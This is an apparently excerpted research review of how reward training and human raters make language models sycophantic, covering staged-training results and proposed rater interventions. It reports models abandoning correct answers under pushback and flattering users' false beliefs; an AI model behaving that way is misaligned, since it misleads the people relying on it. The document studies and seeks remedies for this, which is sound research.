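| 58% | 68% | 9% |

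The strength of 5 is arbitrary, and real agreeing and correcting answers each receive a range of scores. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions to which they had added a mistaken suggestion from the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen one agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

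This supports the account of amplification but is weaker evidence about raters. A reward model may give a correction a low score because raters disliked similar corrections, or because it failed to detect that the correction was right. On most of the questions, the reward models gave corrections higher scores, so stronger optimisation made the chosen answers more truthful.

Tiredness or distress could produce a small bias of the kind that training amplifies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate validation. In one of its illustrations, strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. An evenly divided group would then choose the validating answer 53% of the time instead of 50%. In the example above, that shift would raise the model's rate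 of agreement from 30% to 44%.

Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If a hypothetical 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, and judgments within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings. Developers with detailed records could check whether raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing material.

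### Rating answers to one's own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers (author-coupled rating) than when someone else rates them. A person who puts a false belief into a question usually holds it, whereas an independent rater may not. The conjecture is plausible but untested.

The three collections are consistent with the conjecture but offer little support for it. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF are author-coupled and have the larger gaps, but Community Alignment is partly author-coupled too. A fairer test would compare how Community Alignment's annotators judged answers to the researchers' opening prompts with how they judged answers to their own. The annotators and rules would be the same, although the annotators might have chosen different topics from the researchers.

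Even a clear difference would not prove that authors are defensive. They have more reason than a stranger to feel embarrassed by a correction, but they are also more likely to believe it is wrong even when they feel no embarrassment.

### Models before and after preference training

If raters were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that they train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

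The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. A test by Perez and others measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures whether a model flatters the user or protects their self-image when giving advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
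|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

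The models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. OLMo 3's opinion score later rose by another 11.7 points, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of preferred ones.

Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that was associated with sycophancy. On average, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones, so the preference data did lean towards sycophancy. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning, and those examples activated the pattern about as strongly.

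These results show that models can become sycophantic without preference training, but they are weaker evidence about human raters than they seem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain how the developers of two of the three models made their preference pairs. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged the answers. For OLMo 3, GPT-4.1 judged about half the pairs, and in most of the others the developers treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's. Human bias could also have entered earlier, because stronger chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples.

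Blank and colleagues also found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. When they challenged its correct answers to multiple-choice questions with short remarks such as "Are you sure?", it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations. The model already gave way about 60% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

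The increase seems to have come from a difference between the models that wrote the answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure, and OLMo 3 apparently picked up this tendency from thousands of harmless-looking answers. When the researchers trained a copy on the same kind of pairs with the labels reversed, its rate fell to 0.6%. Pairs that openly rewarded flattery did not cause the increase. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Perfectly fair raters might not have prevented the increase, because they too would often have preferred the large model's better answers.

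Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, suggest why averages may understate the importance of later training. They tested 741 saved copies from 30 series of models, mostly on moral questions. In one question, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote a verdict into the conversation as the model's own answer, then measured whether the model changed it when the user objected.

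Most models already gave way before fine-tuning and preference training. These later stages changed the average rate by a median of 11 percentage points, up or down, but they largely determined which questions a model gave way on. A model's average could therefore stay the same while it gave way less often on some false beliefs and more often on others. Biased ratings could contribute to such a shift, although Huang and Cai did not test this.

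### Three reasons for preferring agreement

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and a rater prefers the answer that agrees. The rater could have any of these reasons:

- She has often told people this herself and doesn't want to have been wrong.
- She believes it but has nothing at stake, and would happily change her mind if someone showed her good evidence.
- She knows it is false but thinks that correcting the user would be unkind.

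A rater judges defensively only when she is protecting her own belief, and the three interventions target this problem. Accountability or payment might also lead a mistaken rater to check the facts, if she has a way to, but self-affirmation would give her no new information. A rater who puts kindness first may be following her idea of a good answer and would need different instructions.

There is good evidence that raters sometimes choose agreement because they are simply mistaken. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to each, one agreeing with the user and one explaining the mistake. The crowdworkers had not written the questions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Some may have already held the misconception and felt attached to it,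 but many were probably just persuaded. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were not significantly more likely to accept the user's view of the problem. This suggests that raters like a gentle tone more than agreement itself. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement if gentle answers in the training data also tended to agree with the user.

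The evidence for defensiveness is more circumstantial. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge the answers to their own prompts, the preference for agreement was stronger among people who seemed closed to criticism. On contested claims, this preference was 18.8 points among users who showed little openness and 6.0 among those who showed a moderate amount. On invalid claims, very open users slightly preferred to be challenged (−3.5 points).

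Defensiveness would produce roughly this pattern. But people who write in a closed way may also be surer of their facts, and someone who is sure of a claim has good reason to doubt an answer that denies it. The gap was also larger for closed users when their claims were valid (21.8 points, compared with 13.4 for very open users), and people can prefer agreement with a true claim without being defensive.

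To separate the three reasons, researchers would have to show the same mixed pairs to the question's authors, to strangers who share its false belief equally firmly, and to strangers who know the belief is false. Suppose these groups chose the agreeing answer 62%, 57% and 52% of the time. The five-point difference between the first two groups would be the best estimate of the effect of the authors' personal stake. The next five points would come from the belief itself, and the two points above 50% from kindness or style. An intervention that completely removed the effect of personal stake would still leave the authors choosing the wrong answer 57% of the time.

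## How the interventions could be built into preference rating

Nobody appears to have tested whether accountability, accuracy payments or self-affirmation make preference raters more willing to choose an answer that corrects a false belief. A company that wanted to use these interventions would have to rely on experiments with other tasks, and the results of the most similar ones are not very encouraging.

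*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested ways of motivating online workers to do a content analysis task. Slides on the experiment, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, list 14 of them, including a warning that someone would review the answers, payment for accuracy, and fines for disagreeing with other workers. Shaw and colleagues found that most had weak effects, but workers became more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and money depended on it. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) reports that the social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. This suggests that accountability consisting only of a warning may not work well.

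Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate tenth, but this did not make them more accurate. The bonus was small, and few people could expect to win it. Many may have been doing their best already. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, which a bonus does not provide. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), a bonus of ten cents per correct answer improved the accuracy of people working with a chatbot by only three percentage points.

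Two other studies did involve preference raters. The gold-question experiment by Liu and colleagues had no group without a bonus. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that trained raters and reworded the questions they were asked, but the aim was to make the raters' choices fit a particular mathematical model of preference.

### One rating session

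Suppose a rater believes that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and asks a chatbot what to do in the meantime. She then has to choose between two replies. One lists sensible things to do while she waits. In the other, the chatbot tells her that no such rule exists and that she should call the police now.

Before seeing either reply, a rater who will judge replies to her own belief spends ten minutes writing about an unrelated value, such as friendship. The exercise has to come early because Critcher and colleagues found that affirmation fails once people have reached a defensive conclusion. Raters with nothing at stake should skip it, since affirmation made unthreatened readers less responsive to strong arguments in experiments by Briñol and colleagues. Nobody knows whether a chatbot's correction threatens people enough for the exercise to help. Given affirmation's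 poor results in politics, a company short of time should probably drop this step first.

She then learns that a reviewer may call her at the end of the day and ask how she made any of her choices. They know each other's names, but she doesn't know his opinions. She has to hear about the call before she reads the replies, because telling people late that they would be accountable did not improve their judgment in Tetlock's experiments. The calls also have to happen often enough for raters to believe they will come, since a written notice had no effect on students or regulators. The claim that this would make her fairer to a correction is an inference, because the experiments on unknown audiences mostly measured how people thought about policies and strangers, not how they reacted to being told they were wrong.

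The reviewer asks the rater about her method because most comparisons have no known right answer. When there is one, the bonus can depend on whether she chose it, since outcome accountability worked better than process accountability in the forecasting tournament.

Next, she looks up the factual claim in her message and records a source, still without seeing the replies. This may be the most useful part of the session, because it also helps raters who are mistaken but not defensive. Kutlu and colleagues found that judgments became more reliable when workers had to support them. A clear graph also corrected political misperceptions much more reliably than affirmation did. Putting the search before the replies rests on an inference that a rater who doesn't yet prefer one reply has less reason to look for a source that favours it. The *ChatBench* researchers worried that a bonus would tempt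 participants to search the web for answers, but here such searches would be welcome.

When the replies appear, she writes one sentence giving the best case for each before choosing. She might note that the first is calm and practical, and that the second could save a day of looking for someone. Writing these sentences is meant to produce the self-criticism that Tetlock and colleagues saw in people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. It could also make her take a bad reply too seriously, as accountable students gave too much weight to useless facts about Robert's tennis.

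The form must ask for the same work whichever reply the rater chooses. Beck and colleagues required some annotators to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, and those annotators marked fewer figures as wrong. Requiring a reason only from raters who reject the reply that agrees with them would likewise discourage them from rejecting it.

Some of the day's comparisons are gold questions, and her bonus rises with the share she gets right. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of people working with AI, advises researchers to reward something that reflects the real goal and does not encourage bias. If the reply that corrects the user were the right choice in 80% of gold questions, a rater could score 80% by always choosing it. The company should therefore include equal numbers of gold questions in which the user is right and wrong,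 so that this strategy scores only 50%. Payment made people more accurate about unwelcome headlines, but we can only infer that raters would take the same care over comparisons that do not affect their bonus.

### Guessing what the company wants

Even when the reviewer's opinion is hidden, raters can learn the company's from its guidelines and, if they get feedback on gold questions, from which answers it considers right. They may then choose what they think the company would choose, much as Tetlock's participants shifted towards an audience's views when they knew them.

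Guessing what the company would choose does little harm on plain matters of fact. If a rater privately still believes in the 24-hour rule but chooses the correction because the company would, the reward model learns from the right choice. Guessing becomes a problem when the comparison has no right answer. A rater who concludes that the company likes bluntness may choose a harsh reply for someone grieving, and one who thinks she has detected the company's politics may favour replies that match them.

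The company could use several reviewers who disagree, hide the gold answers from them, and give them no control over raters' pay. This would help, but raters could still adopt whatever style of reasoning their reviewers respect, as the advertising staff did.

### Defending a choice already made

Asking raters why they chose a reply may reveal very little. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In four comparisons per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

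One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications after unnoticed swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a reviewer could not have used length or writing time to tell them apart.

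The 91% failure rate may overstate how unaware people were of the swap, because they couldn't see the two answers side by side, and 40% of them showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. They also had little reason to care about the answers. Someone whose own belief was at issue might notice a swap more easily, but would also have more reason to defend whatever she had chosen. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before committing to a choice. The reviewer in the session above should therefore start with the source and the two sentences the rater recorded before choosing, and check whether they support her choice.

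Repeating comparisons creates a similar problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing raters the same item in different sessions, in different words or in a different order, to find out whether they have a stable preference. This is a sensible diagnostic, but if pay depends on consistency, a rater who has changed her mind for good reasons loses money by admitting it. The company should not tie pay to answers on the repeats, and should space them out, so that raters are less likely to remember what they chose.

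### When there is no right answer to pay for

Many comparisons are matters of taste, and some ratings may not express any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some people answer without having an opinion, and others form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Raters also understand the instructions differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and both can rate consistently. These differences can affect the data considerably. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

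Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be a poor choice for mixed pairs if most raters favour the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, and each rater earns ten cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Choosing the agreeing answer then earns six cents on average, and choosing the correction earns four. Raters who notice this will move towards the agreeing answer, which raises its average payment further. Fining workers for disagreeing with each other would create the same problem, although it was one of the two most successful schemes in the experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

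The other successful scheme was the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) introduced for questions without a known answer. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the highest scores go to answers that are more common than predicted. If raters expect 70% to choose agreement and 30% to choose the correction, but 40% choose the correction, then the correction scores better. This removes the advantage of siding with the majority. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes a simpler system of bonuses and penalties for pairwise comparisons and tests it on data about people's preferences in sushi and music.

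Both schemes reward sincerity, so they could reduce expressive responding. They would not help with a rater who dislikes what the correction says and therefore sincerely believes it is worse. For real matters of taste, the best a company can do is probably to pay a flat wage and explain in the instructions what "helpful" means.

### Long shifts and ordinary users

Most affirmation experiments last less than an hour, while a rater may work all day. The effect of ten minutes of writing could easily fade by the afternoon, and nobody has measured how quickly. Repeating the exercise after lunch might help, but raters asked to write about friendship every day could soon find it a chore and copy the previous day's essay. The repeat would also come too late for any comparisons the rater had already judged defensively.

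The session does not apply to ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. They have no contract, reviewer or gold questions, and they usually judge replies to their own messages. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 398 people to differently instructed versions of the same chatbot, which they used to discuss policy or improve an email. In separate tests, a version told to put accuracy first stayed correct under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for an extremely sycophantic version told to agree with the user. But people liked the accurate version less, and their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

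These people were not knowingly rewarding falsehoods, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions they did not ask. But a developer could not have detected the difference between 59.6% and 8.7% from their approval. Developers should treat such clicks as evidence of satisfaction and measure accuracy another way.

### A trial

A proper test would include every combination of reviewer or no reviewer, accuracy bonus or fixed payment, and affirmation or control essay. The fixed payment should equal the average bonus, or the test couldn't separate the effect of paying for accuracy from the effect of paying more. The control essay should be about a value unimportant to the rater rather than a failure, since recalling a failure may itself make people defensive. Raters in all these conditions would look up claims and write the two sentences. Comparing them with a separate group that only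 chose between replies would show what those tasks contribute.

In the first session, all participants would judge the same list of checkable statements, some true and some false, and write a message to a chatbot about each one they believed. A week later, half would rate replies to their own messages. The others would rate replies to messages from strangers who had made the same mistakes, so both groups would share the beliefs in the messages but only the first would have written them. Replies that agree and replies that disagree should have the same mix of tones, because raters may choose a reply for its kindness.

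Each mixed pair needs a counterpart in which one reply disputes a correct claim by the user. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake harsher raters for fairer ones. The hypothetical figures below show the difference.

| Raters | Choose agreement when the user is wrong | Choose agreement when the user is right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | 55% | 74% | 19 |
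| Fairer | 52% | 74% | 22 |
| Only harsher | 52% | 71% | 19 |

Even a fall from 55% to 52% would be worth having, since in the earlier example of amplification it lowered the trained model's rate of agreement with a false belief from 54% to 39%. But it takes many judgments to detect. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments per group is

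(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.03² ≈ 4,330.

To detect a three-point change in the last column of the table, each group would need about 7,700 judgments of each kind of pair.

Judgments by the same rater are not independent, because some people consistently lean towards agreement. If each rater judges m mixed pairs and the correlation within raters is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 300 raters. The table gives the number of raters per group for other cases.

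| Mixed pairs per rater | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 630 | 820 |
| 20 | 420 | 630 |
| 50 | 300 | 510 |
| 100 | 260 | 470 |

Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with a factor of 1.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 when each person makes ten judgments. Preferences may vary more between people than errors in reading emissions tables do, so 0.05 may not be too cautious.

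Few authors will hold 50 false beliefs that researchers can check, so ten mixed pairs per author is more realistic. The same raters can be used to test all three interventions, and 1,260 raters would be enough to detect a three-point effect of any one intervention, averaged over authors and strangers. Detecting that effect among authors alone would take 2,520 raters. It would take about 5,000 to show that an intervention's effect is three points larger for authors than for strangers, a comparison that matters most for self-affirmation.

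Many participants will not come back for the second session. Beck and colleagues surveyed 3,187 people and invited them to a task a week later, which 39% completed. At that rate, a trial with 2,520 raters would need to start with about 6,500 people. If the first session took 15 minutes and the second two hours, paying everyone $15 an hour would cost about $100,000, plus the reviewers' time.

Raters who can no longer reject a correction might start finding fault with its style, so the researchers should also ask for some ratings that don't affect any bonus, such as how respectful or well written each reply was. A third session without the interventions would show whether the effect lasts.

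How accurately a reward model predicts the resulting choices is a poor measure of the trial's success. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices used to train a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so an important change confined to mixed pairs could barely affect accuracy.

### Costs and other remedies

The reviewer and the essay would cost much less than the extra work on each comparison. Suppose a rater earns $30 an hour and makes 1,000 comparisons in a 40-hour week. Ten minutes of writing a day would cost $25 a week. A weekly half-hour call with a reviewer who earns $60 an hour would cost $45 for both people's time. If looking up claims and writing the two sentences added one minute per comparison, they would cost $500 a week. Kutlu and colleagues found that experienced workers could give reasons in almost no extra time, but looking up unfamiliar claims may never become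 that quick. Limiting these tasks to the one comparison in ten where a factual claim matters would reduce their cost to $50 a week.

Having an expert recheck the 100 to 500 comparisons that Liu and colleagues consider necessary for most datasets would cost $240 to $1,200 per rater at the same speed and pay. The weekly call is cheaper because it covers only a few comparisons. The call is meant to change how raters judge and is a poor way to measure how well they judge.

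Having someone other than the author judge the replies may be cheaper and more effective. Suppose, as before, that authors choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, strangers who share the false belief 57%, and strangers who know better 52%. If a third of strangers share the belief, independent raters will choose agreement about 54% of the time, whereas removing the authors' personal stake would only bring them down to 57%. These figures are invented, but independent raters should have the advantage whenever a smaller share of them than of authors holds the false belief. However, strangers know less about what the author wanted, especially when the question concerns the author's own life or work.

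Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require changing how raters judge answers. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. If raters choose agreement in 55% of mixed pairs and all agreeing answers have the same score, the penalty is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In the earlier example, the model would then agree with the false belief 30% of the time, the same as before training. Without the penalty, it would agree 39% of the time even if raters chose agreement in only 52% of pairs.

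In theory, the penalty therefore does better than a fairly successful intervention. But it requires a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them. Suppose the detector misses one in five answers that agree with a false claim and wrongly flags one in ten corrections. After training, the model would agree with false claims 38% of the time, and the detector would miss 41% of those answers, up from 20%, because training favours agreeing answers that escape the penalty. If the developer also mistakenly penalised agreement with true claims, the model would learn to dispute them.

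Using a language model as the detector introduces its own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than models trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. The researchers suggest auditing preference data by whether the user's claim was valid and rebalancing it before training. This also depends on judging validity correctly.

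These remedies have a practical advantage over changes to the rating session, such as adding a reviewer or a bonus, because they can be used on preference data that has already been collected. Independent raters can judge old pairs again, and a developer can apply a penalty to a reward model trained on old choices.
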